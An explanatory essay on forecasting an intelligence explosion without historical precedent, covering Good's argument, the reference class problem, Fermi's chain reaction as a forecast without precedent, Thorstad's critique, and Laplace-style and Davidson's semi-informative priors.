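# Forecasting an intelligence explosion without historical precedent

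## What an intelligence explosion is and what would count as a precedent

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven improvement of AI raises capabilities far faster than human researchers could alone. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s, arguing that a machine skilled enough at designing machines would start a chain of ever better ones. As of December 2026, AI measurably speeds up AI research. But no intelligence explosion has been completed, so forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate when one will come or how fast it will go.

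### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. The rest of his argument can be laid out in four steps.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any person does.
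3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
4. The better machine is also a better designer, and the step repeats.

I. J. Good thought that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He declined to guess what principles those designs would be based on.

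Good left the fourth step implicit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it out as a chain in which each system creates another that is better at AI research than itself. The time from one system to the next is the generation time. Good's premises don't specify how long that is or how much better each machine is than the one before, and both matter a great deal. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gains keep halving, then every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the chain never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

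The argument therefore needs a further premise about the size of the gains. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's version, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Most of the current debate uses a related idea from economics, returns to research, which is how much progress a given increase in research effort produces after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

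Good was less certain than "unquestionably" suggests. A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he would have bet against it. There he described the same process, starting with a simple machine. Engineers build a machine with about the potential of a small lizard, then, at much greater expense, one with the potential of a baby. They educate it, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. By "explosive" he meant far faster than anything before it in any science.

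### Four ideas that people run together

AI helping with AI research is the most ordinary of the four and has been happening for years. Ord's examples include a 2016 system that found better algorithms for training neural networks and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the arithmetic that neural networks mostly consist of). More recently, AI has written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. The AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI progress is faster than it would be if AI did not help with AI research. A factor of 1 means no help, and a factor of 2 means two years of unassisted progress in one year.

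Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, whether or not the result is explosive. A program that finds a quicker way to multiply matrices speeds up training, but there is no feedback loop unless the faster training produces a program that is better at AI research. Ord uses the term very broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work, where a system edits its own files, where it builds an entirely new system, and where the gains soon fizzle out. On this usage, someone can accept that recursive self-improvement is already under way and still doubt that it will ever lead to an explosion.

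An intelligence explosion is one possible outcome of that loop. Yudkowsky sorts the outcomes using k, a number from nuclear physics that is roughly how many new neutrons each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, grows if k is a little above 1, and explodes if k is far above 1. The corresponding outcomes for AI are a "fizzle", in which reinvested intelligence yields less and less; a "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy; and an explosion, in which an AI improves itself on short timescales without waiting for new chip factories. He offers the pile as a simple starting case and says he is not arguing by analogy.

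MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set a lower threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is chiefly concerned with a century's worth of technological progress arriving in less than ten years. Total research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while by their estimate AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. Once there is about as much AI labour as human labour, the total grows at roughly the rate of AI labour. They distinguish this growth in research effort from two things it might cause, a "technology explosion" across the sciences and an "industrial explosion" in physical production. The distinction matters because an economy can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI designing better AI.

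The last of the four, a mathematical singularity, is the finite date at which a fitted growth curve reaches infinity. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit inside four years. Growth whose rate rises with size fast enough to produce a singularity is called hyperbolic. Ord, who takes the example from a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, is not sure that anyone in the field believes the real quantity will reach infinity. Researchers in the field expect the equation to stop matching reality before then.

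An intelligence explosion can happen without a singularity, or even a change in the shape of the growth curve. Ord points out that if AI made AI research run at a steady ten times its human-only pace, each year would bring a decade of progress. That would be an intelligence explosion by any ordinary standard, so showing that infinite growth is impossible does not rule one out.

### When, and how fast

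Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a particular level of capability or impact. Two people who answer 2030 and 2045 may differ only in which level they have in mind. One common choice is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation as a whole, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Another is the superhuman AI researcher, a level reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

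Take-off is the course and speed of progress from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It is a separate question from the date, since take-off could come soon or late and be slow or sudden in either case. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that the date would be 1978. In his 1965 paper, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one. These misses count against his sense of timing but not against his four steps, since none of the steps includes a date.

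The lack of a precedent makes it hard to estimate both when an intelligence explosion would begin and how fast it would proceed. Estimating the date from history would require knowing how long such events usually take to arrive, and none has arrived. Estimating the speed would require data from at least one complete run, including how long it lasted, whether the generation time shrank along the way, and where progress levelled off. Someone who knew the date for certain would still not know whether take-off would last weeks or decades. Yudkowsky thinks people probably can't know the date in the present state of understanding, but he has more hope of learning whether reinvested intelligence compounds at all.

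Speed matters because people don't speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

### Words for predicting from the past

A forecast can take the inside view, which means predicting from the workings of the case itself, or the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases. Suppose a family wants to know how long their kitchen renovation will take. Their builder takes the inside view by estimating the time for each part of the job (stripping out the old units, moving the pipes, plastering, fitting the new cabinets) and arrives at six weeks. The family could instead take the outside view by asking the neighbours. If twenty households on the street have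 redone their kitchens and fourteen of the jobs took more than ten weeks, the family might expect theirs to take more than ten weeks too, even if they know nothing about how the work is done.

The twenty kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, here fourteen in twenty, or 70%. Somebody has to choose the class, and the choice can determine the prediction. This builder's own past jobs, kitchens in houses of the same age, and all home improvements in the city might each give a different rate, and nothing about the kitchen itself settles which one is right. People usually disagree only mildly about the right class for a kitchen, but for an intelligence explosion the narrowest class is empty, and every wider class includes cases that somebody will say are not really similar.

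Good prediction is possible even without precedents. On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, so there was no record of earlier piles to consult. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become able to sustain a reaction between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. As his team drew out the last control rod, he announced that this time the neutron count would climb without levelling off. The count doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Fermi's prediction was a pure inside view, and it worked because he understood neutrons and uranium atoms. Yudkowsky, who tells the story, adds that nobody understands nearly as well how hard it is to improve a thinking machine.

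When neither view clearly applies, the situation may be one of deep uncertainty, in which informed people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. Under ordinary uncertainty, the family doesn't know whether the plasterer will fall ill, but everyone has roughly the same idea of how often plasterers do. If the family wanted a kitchen that would still suit whoever lives in the house in 2090, informed people could disagree about whether the residents will cook at home, what they will cook with, and even what would count as evidence. The sensible course may be to install cabinets that are easy to move.

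### Three tests for a precedent

Almost anything that grew quickly resembles an intelligence explosion in some way, so it helps to define a true precedent in advance. It would meet three conditions.

1. The thing improved is the thing that does the improving.
2. The gain feeds back into the next round without waiting on a slow outside input.
3. People observed the process to its end.

The first condition excludes most of technology. A better umbrella keeps off more rain, but it contributes nothing to the design of umbrellas.

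The second is easier to miss, because a loop can exist and still have very little effect. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagines a friend on $100,000 a year who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it yields each year. The friend has used his earnings to raise his earnings once, and now makes $100,500 a year indefinitely. The money compounds only if he keeps reinvesting the proceeds. Yudkowsky then considers chip-making, where engineers use computers to design better computers, and asks how much faster the next chips would arrive if the engineers had machines from ten years in the future. He guesses hardly at all, perhaps a doubling every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. He acknowledges that he doesn't work at Intel, the chip-maker he had in mind, and so can't really answer the question, and a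 commenter objects that engineers could not even simulate modern chips on old hardware. The commenter may have been right about chips, but the thought experiment is still a good way to check a candidate precedent, by considering whether a sudden gain for the improvers would speed up the next round of improvement.

The third condition is needed because growth curves that start the same way can end very differently. Ord notes that exponential growth often turns out to have been the bottom of an S-curve. If a process met the first two conditions and people then watched it peter out, it would be just as good a precedent as a runaway process, but it would support a different forecast.

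A compiler that compiles itself is an easy test case. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a machine can run, and programmers often write one in the language it translates so that it can process its own source code. GCC's *Makefile Targets*, part of the manual for a widely used free compiler, describes building the compiler three times, first with whatever compiler the machine already has, then each time with the result of the previous build. The last two builds should be the same, and programmers compare them to check that the compiler works properly.

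This candidate passes the first test because the compiler is both the tool and the product, but it fails the second. A good compiler can make itself run faster, but the faster version still translates code the same way, so compiling it again adds nothing. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is like buying a single bond. Any further gain has to wait for a human programmer to think of a better way to translate code and write it in, which is a very slow outside input.

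The compiler fails the third test because the longer process, in which programmers use compilers to write better compilers, is still going on. A forecaster might learn something about compounding from that process. The loop that people see finish every day is only a single round of improvement.

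## The argument from missing precedent, premise by premise

It is tempting to conclude that without a precedent, nobody can forecast an intelligence explosion with any confidence. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A reliable forecast needs either a record of similar cases or a model tested on such cases.
2. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion.
3. The nearest classes of past events give conflicting answers, and no agreed rule picks among them.
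4. Nobody has tested the models of the process in the range that matters.
5. So confident dates and speeds are unwarranted.

Premise 2 is true. AI already helps with AI research, but nobody has seen how that feedback loop ends. The other premises are harder to judge. Premise 3 concerns the outside view, and premises 1 and 4 mostly concern the inside view.

### One event, several base rates

Premise 3 is a case of the reference class problem, which the English logician John Venn described in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine Englishmen in ten but helps nine in ten people who have tuberculosis, and that John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both statistics are correct, but Smith's chance of doing well there is about 10% if his doctor goes by the figure for Englishmen and 90% if he goes by the figure for people with tuberculosis.

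Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, if somebody has counted enough of them. If nobody has, the rule doesn't help, because neither of the two original classes is narrower than the other. Narrowing the class further eventually leaves only Smith.

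Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects the main rivals to the frequency theory of probability, including versions of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Many philosophers had thought it was a problem only for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek thought some versions of the rival theories avoid it, but only by leaving it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Smith's chance given that he is English and his chance given that he has tuberculosis are then two different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. But Hájek conceded that this leaves open which one the doctor should act on.

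Forecasters of an intelligence explosion have the same problem with far less data. They can place the event, AI-driven improvement of AI turning into a runaway process, in three classes.

- Large shifts in economic growth, the class that the economist Robin Hanson used in *Economics of the Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum. Farming and industry each led to much faster growth, which makes two out of two.
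- Trends that somebody extrapolated to infinity. As Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*, the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a 1960 model in which world population became infinite by 2026, a year that is nearly over. That makes none out of two.
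- Uranium piles. Physicists built thirty that could not sustain a reaction before they completed the one that did, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). That makes one out of thirty-one.

None of the three base rates, 100%, 0% and about 3%, deserves much trust. Farming and industry are in the first class because growth sped up after them, so the rate was bound to be 100%. Adams's prediction and the population model are well known partly because they were so wrong. The physicists kept the thirty piles small on purpose. Correcting for these things requires knowledge of how each process works, which is the inside view that the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary.

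Statistical methods are a sensible way to choose between reference classes when there are hundreds of recorded outcomes. The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts borrow a standard method for comparing statistical models, which favours models that fit the data well and penalises extra detail. Two growth transitions provide almost no data to fit, so premise 3 holds.

### The dispute over the outside view

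People accept these difficulties because the inside view has a poor record of its own. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described this problem in their 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which the EA Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* lists as a basic source.

A 2002 study of Christmas shopping shows that planning in detail can make forecasts less accurate. One group said where, when and how they would shop, and on average expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a date, expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Students who expected to hand in an assignment ten days early handed it in one day early. They said they had usually finished similar work one day early too, so they already knew the right base rate but hadn't used it.

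Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on a shared blog in late 2008. One of their main disagreements was whether earlier jumps in growth could be used to forecast the effects of AI. The collected debate begins with a piece by Hanson about companies that make tools for improving other tools. Tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. Hanson observed that such cycles contribute to ordinary economic growth, and that conditions are sometimes especially favourable for a set of tools to improve one another. On this view, AI that improves AI is a new case of something economists already study, and earlier jumps in growth are a reasonable guide to the next.

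Yudkowsky thought the mechanism mattered more than the earlier jumps. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008) he said he was predicting only a qualitative speed-up, while Hanson was extending the graph of those jumps. Hanson later objected that he had offered many arguments besides that projection. He also thought that the two views differ only in degree, and that what matters is whether a view's concepts have proved useful elsewhere. That is a fair demand to make of Yudkowsky, because nobody had tested a theory of self-improving minds, whereas economists had tested their concepts on many markets and industries.

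Another example in the debate was Enrico Fermi's 1942 uranium pile, which Yudkowsky (2008) used in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* to show that a regular, repeating process can change abruptly. Raising the pile's neutron multiplication factor, k, slightly from 0.9994 to 1.0006 turns a reaction that dies away into one that keeps growing. Someone who assumed that a pile with 57 layers of bricks would behave much like one with 56 could have caused a disaster.

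One reader turned the Fermi example against Yudkowsky. Fermi had a well-established theory that made a definite prediction, the reader argued, so Hanson was the one in Fermi's position, and Yudkowsky was like a bystander warning that theories can be wrong. Another reader replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism he could test, while Hanson had a rough trend line through a few historical events, and that Yudkowsky hadn't produced a mathematical model either. The second reader seems right, so nobody in the debate was in Fermi's position.

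By 2021 people were using "outside view" to mean much more than its original sense of forecasting from a reference class of similar past cases. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo collected examples, including extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he worried that people trusted the other methods because of the good reputation of reference classes. He proposed that people drop the term and name the method they were using. He also quoted someone who thought that any attempt to understand an AI take-off had to rely on the outside view because nobody had seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view works best when there are plenty of past cases.

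Yudkowsky doubted that new vocabulary would help. He expected people to adopt the term "reference class forecasting" and go on picking whichever class gave the answer they wanted. He suggested that if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. One commenter objected that even treating this year's Christmas shopping as similar to last year's is a judgement call, which is true, though that judgement is much easier. Farming and industry both changed what people worked on, while an intelligence explosion would change who does the research. By Yudkowsky's test, comparing an intelligence explosion to those earlier changes is an analogy. Analogies can still be informative, but the Christmas study is no evidence that they are reliable.

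### A forecast without a precedent

The nuclear chain reaction is the strongest counterexample to premise 1. The physicist Leo Szilard first hypothesised it in 1933, according to the American Physical Society. That same year Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The record supported Rutherford, since physicists could then split only a handful of nuclei with a great deal of work. Szilard relied on a mechanism instead, reasoning that if splitting one atom released neutrons that split more atoms, the process could sustain itself. But he couldn't have used this mechanism to predict a date, because nobody knew of a material that would sustain the reaction.

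Two German scientists split uranium in 1938, and in 1939 Szilard, Fermi and their colleagues found that splitting uranium atoms released additional neutrons. This didn't settle whether a pile could sustain a chain reaction, because some neutrons escape and impurities absorb others. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, physicists in 1941 still didn't know whether they could ever get k above 1.

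They used small piles to find out. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gives the results. For an infinitely large lattice of uranium metal and graphite, the tests implied a k of 1.07. For uranium oxide the figure was 1.03 or 1.04, depending on the graphite. A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, so the remaining question was how large it had to be.

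Fermi's team answered this while they were building the pile. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity, A. If k for an infinite lattice were exactly 1, A would grow in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, R, so R²/A would stay constant as the team added layers. If it is above 1, A approaches infinity as the pile nears its critical size, so R²/A falls towards zero. The team plotted R²/A against the number of layers and extended the line to zero to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical.

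The earlier tests alone would have given a poor forecast. The pile reached critical size at only three-quarters of the height in the most cautious estimates, and Smyth concludes that the test values of k had been too low. Fermi accurately predicted the critical layer from readings of the pile itself.

Premise 1 is therefore false as it stands. Fermi relied on a model whose parts physicists had measured separately, and on readings from smaller piles that followed the same rules. He had no record of earlier chain reactions, and no one had tested his model on one. Someone could defend the premise by counting the small piles as "similar cases", but then today's partly automated AI research should probably count as one too, and premise 2 would matter much less.

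Good physics did not guarantee an accurate prediction, either. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares the pile with Castle Bravo, a later hydrogen bomb test that was three times as powerful as its designers expected. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react, and it did. Fermi's first run of the pile produced about half a watt, so he avoided many of the complications that appear at higher power.

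### What AI forecasters have and lack

AI forecasters have a mechanism, as Szilard did in 1933, and they are starting to get measurements, but they don't have an agreed value of k. This is partly because discoveries, unlike neutrons, are not interchangeable. When Yudkowsky told the story of the pile, he acknowledged that a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code over and over, so a self-improving AI wouldn't grow at a smooth, calculable rate as the pile did. He suggested looking for an average across many discoveries. Economists do something similar when they estimate returns to research.

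AI companies can also run a version of the small-scale tests by measuring how much faster their researchers work with AI's help and repeating the measurement with each new model. Extrapolating from the results is harder than it was in Chicago, where the same equations applied to the pile's twentieth layer and its fifty-seventh. When AI goes from doing part of the research to doing all of it, people no longer choose the problems or check the answers. That change might remove the main source of delay or the thing that kept the research on track.

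Forecasters also lack a quantity like R²/A, which in theory must reach zero at the threshold. Ord gives examples of growth equations that differ only slightly in one exponent, but one curve reaches infinity at a finite date and the other never does. A few years of noisy data would probably not be enough to tell them apart.

Premise 4 is true, and a more serious problem for AI than it was for the pile. Nobody had tested Fermi's theory above a k of 1 either, but he had good reason to think the same rules applied on both sides. AI researchers are perhaps closest to the physicists of 1939, who had seen the extra neutrons but didn't know whether a pile could sustain a chain reaction. Premise 1 can be repaired by allowing for models whose parts people have measured and which they have good reason to extend. With that change, it follows that confident forecasts of dates and speeds are unwarranted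 for now. Better measurements could change that, as they did for the pile between 1939 and 1942.

### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad draws the stronger conclusion that people should give the "singularity hypothesis" a low probability until its advocates produce much better evidence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may get close to human intelligence, but he doubts that growth would then keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning that it has a low prior probability (its probability before anyone considers the specific evidence) and so needs strong evidence to become credible. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow, including that ideas become harder to find and that a single bottleneck can hold up an entire process.

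Thorstad then examines whether two well-known defenders of the hypothesis have supplied the evidence. The first, David Chalmers, supports his proportionality thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers thinks a relatively small difference in ability explains why Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the gains would stay proportional through many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

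The other is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who models the growth of machine intelligence as design effort divided by the difficulty of making further improvements. In one version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. This version assumes that improvement gets easier as machines get more intelligent. Bostrom supports that assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and supposes that the effort behind the doublings was roughly constant. But Thorstad points out that the research effort needed for each doubling rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

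These are good objections to Chalmers and Bostrom, but the appeal to a low prior is weaker. To support it, Thorstad points to how unusual the proposed growth rates are, which in effect puts AI in the class of things that grew quickly for a while. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. The 2019 United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Somebody who began with Hanson's class would find an abrupt speed-up much less surprising. The reference class problem therefore makes it hard to be confident in Thorstad's low prior too.

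Ord answers examples like population by arguing that a growth model can be useful without being right forever. If AI levels off only after improving by many orders of magnitude, a hyperbolic curve might describe most of the rise and be wrong only about the end. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* makes a similar point with bullets, which pierce skin even though their speed is limited.

Thorstad's hypothesis is also much stronger than most people who plan for AI need to worry about. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he regards as too slow for what most advocates have in mind. If AI compressed thirty years of progress into three and then plateaued, that could fall well short of his hypothesis, but governments would still have only three years to adjust. A low probability for Thorstad's hypothesis doesn't imply a low probability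 for this smaller speedup.

Fisher and Severini similarly separate people who think AI will inevitably transform society from people who think it probably will, and they place an especially heavy burden on the first group. They also find that believers and sceptics disagree mostly about how to read the history of technology, and much less about technical facts. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity in the mid-2040s, accepts that each technology levels off but thinks that new ones take over quickly enough to keep overall progress exponential. A sceptic can accept all the data on his charts and still doubt that the pattern will continue.

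### Why missing precedent favours neither "soon" nor "far off"

If one person thinks an intelligence explosion will begin in five years and another thinks it will begin in two hundred, neither expects to have seen one by now. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. The absence of an explosion so far has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds between them. It does rule out dates that have already passed, including both of I. J. Good's.

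Concluding that an intelligence explosion is far off because none has happened requires a further assumption, usually that the future will resemble the recent past. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Brian Holtz objected that two transitions in all of human history are too few to establish a law about the next one. The forecaster Ege Erdil agreed that in general nobody can assume such a law, but replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will continue forever either. A forecast of "business as usual" needs support like any other forecast.

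The opposite inference, from "nobody can rule it out" to "it is coming soon", has the same flaw. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, one character wants to keep adding bricks to a pile that nobody understands because scientists can't agree where the danger begins, and another replies that this should make him more worried. The second character is right to be cautious, but if nobody knows where the threshold is, it could as easily be a hundred layers away as one. Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions, since Rutherford expected no power from the atom less than ten years before Fermi's pile was running, and Adams expected infinite progress by 2025.

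Years without an explosion can count as evidence if the forecaster also assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of an explosion starting. Each year without one then lowers the forecaster's estimate of that chance, by an amount that depends on their initial estimate and the year they started counting.

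## Base rates for something that has never happened

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how far a record like this should move the estimate. His example was the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. The obvious estimate, the share of past days on which it rose, is already 100% after three mornings. For an event that has never happened, the same method gives a probability of zero, however short the record.

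### Laplace's rule

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A run of n failures has probability (1 − p)^n. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the initial weight on each value of p by that probability, so the high values lose nearly all their weight. Averaging over what remains gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds. In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record.

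Someone who expects the task to be hard can add more imaginary failures. With one imaginary success and b imaginary failures, the chance of success on the first trial is 1/(b + 1). Statisticians call this a Beta(1, b) prior. It weights each value of p in proportion to (1 − p)^(b − 1), and b = 1 gives Laplace's version. Real failures simply add to the imaginary ones, so after n of them the chance that the next trial fails is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). The chance that the next m trials all fail is

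(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(b + n + m).

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m).

To apply this to an intelligence explosion, a forecaster could count each year since 1956 as a trial, because people usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College that summer. That makes n = 70, if the current speed-up in AI research doesn't count as the start of an explosion. With Laplace's b = 1, the chance of ten more failures is 71/81, so the chance of an explosion within ten years is 12.3%. A forecaster who would have given the first year a 1 in 300 chance has b = 299. The chance of ten more failures is then 369/379, so the chance of an explosion is 2.6%. The first estimate is nearly five times the second, though both use the same evidence.

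| Chance in the first year | b | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures | Further years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 12.3% | 71 |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 7.8% | 119 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 5.6% | 169 |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 2.6% | 369 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 0.9% | 1,069 |

The seventy failures lower an optimist's forecast far more than a sceptic's. Before the first trial, Laplace's prior gives a 91% chance of success within ten years, and the failures bring that down to 12.3%. For someone who began with a chance of 1 in 1,000 for the first year, the ten-year forecast falls only from 1.0% to 0.9%. However optimistic the starting point, this calculation can't now give more than 10/80, or 12.5%. The record is therefore a decent argument against being nearly certain of an explosion within ten years, but it can't help anyone choose between 1% and 10%.

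Even the 12.5% ceiling depends on when the count begins. Someone who thinks an explosion was impossible until AI could do part of the research itself might count only the last five years. Laplace's rule then gives a 62.5% chance of an explosion within ten years, while b = 299 gives 3.2%.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) made the fullest use of this method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. An intelligence explosion is a different event, which might begin with systems that are good at AI research and not much else, or might not follow AGI at all. But both forecasts involve estimating a probability from nothing but failures.

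Davidson imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and heard once a year how many people worked on AI, how much computation they used, and that nobody had built AGI yet. He asked what this person should have believed about AGI in 2021.

Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected the rule, partly because it would have given a 91% chance of AGI in the field's first ten years, though very ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast. He also objected that the 91% depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It becomes 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. He compared the rule to predicting that a building that has stood for a month will stand for about one more.

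He fixed this by choosing a first-trial probability that gave sensible probabilities over longer periods, such as the first 50 or 100 years of effort. Changing the length of a trial then makes no real difference, because the probability per trial changes with it. He called the result "semi-informative" because he based the first-trial probability partly on the record of other projects, using four reference classes.

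He thought the most relevant class was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years. Because a list of only successes overstates the success rate, his cautious estimate was a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, which implies a 25% chance within a century. His optimistic estimate for the first year was 1 in 50.

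Davidson checked the starting chance against the technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If the same method, applied to all of them, predicted too many world-changing inventions, the starting chance had to be too high. He used this to argue for a figure below 1 in 100, though he put little trust in the exact number. He also got an upper limit of 1 in 130 from past developments that had transformed work and society, assuming there had been two.

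The fourth class was notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts, a research group, had found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. This class had the best data of the four, but Davidson rated it the least informative because he doubted that solving a conjecture is much like developing AGI.

He combined the four by judgement and arrived at a central estimate of 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. This doesn't solve the reference class problem, and he acknowledged that others could reasonably pick different classes or differ from his numbers by a factor of three.

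A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a summary of the model, thought the first-trial probability was a useless input. The commenter argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial", so it can't have a sensible probability, let alone one that bears on all the later trials. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, but in this model a first-year chance of 1 in 300 is equivalent to even odds of success within 299 years, and someone can have an opinion about those odds without picturing the first year. That opinion is still a guess, but it is a more natural one to make.

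A related complaint is that the chance of success surely wasn't constant. Davidson agreed that AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957, and tried versions of the model in which researchers must solve several independent problems to reach AGI. With the chance of success within a century held fixed, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two such problems and to 6.9% with a hundred. The change is small because the model contains no information about how many of the problems researchers have already solved, so it allows for the possibility that only one is left.

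### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of how hard people have tried, so Davidson ran the calculation again, counting each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as a trial. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required, and because research tends to have diminishing returns.

To set the chance per trial, he assumed that his yearly figures suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. AI research was growing at about 11%, judging by the number of published papers, so each year counted as about two and a half trials. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 become about 159 trials, and the 16 years from then to 2036 become about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, against 4% when he counted calendar years. Faster growth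 raises the estimate because, with a starting chance this low, the extra future trials outweigh the extra past failures.

He also counted 1% increases in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. He assumed that by 2036 computation would become a hundred times cheaper and the largest training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. This gave 15%, partly because he put half the weight on a much later starting date, which excludes most of the failures.

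Davidson then averaged the three ways of counting, giving each 30% of the initial weight in his central case and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He adjusted these weights for the failures to develop AGI so far. To explain why, he described a button that has an 80% chance of making a popping sound on each press if a coin landed heads, and a 1% chance if it landed tails. After one silent press, the probability of heads falls from 50% to about 17%. In the same way, a version of the model that assigned a high probability to AGI by 2020 should lose weight to one that didn't.

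His final estimates were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With inputs he considered extreme but defensible, the estimate for 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%, and the estimate for 2100 ranged from 5% to 35%.

Davidson deliberately excluded from these numbers what AI systems could do, how quickly they were improving, how much computation AGI might need, and what AI researchers expected. In 2021 he thought the excluded evidence made AGI less likely in the next few years, since the systems of the time were far from it. When he also assumed that nobody would build AGI by 2025, his estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remained.

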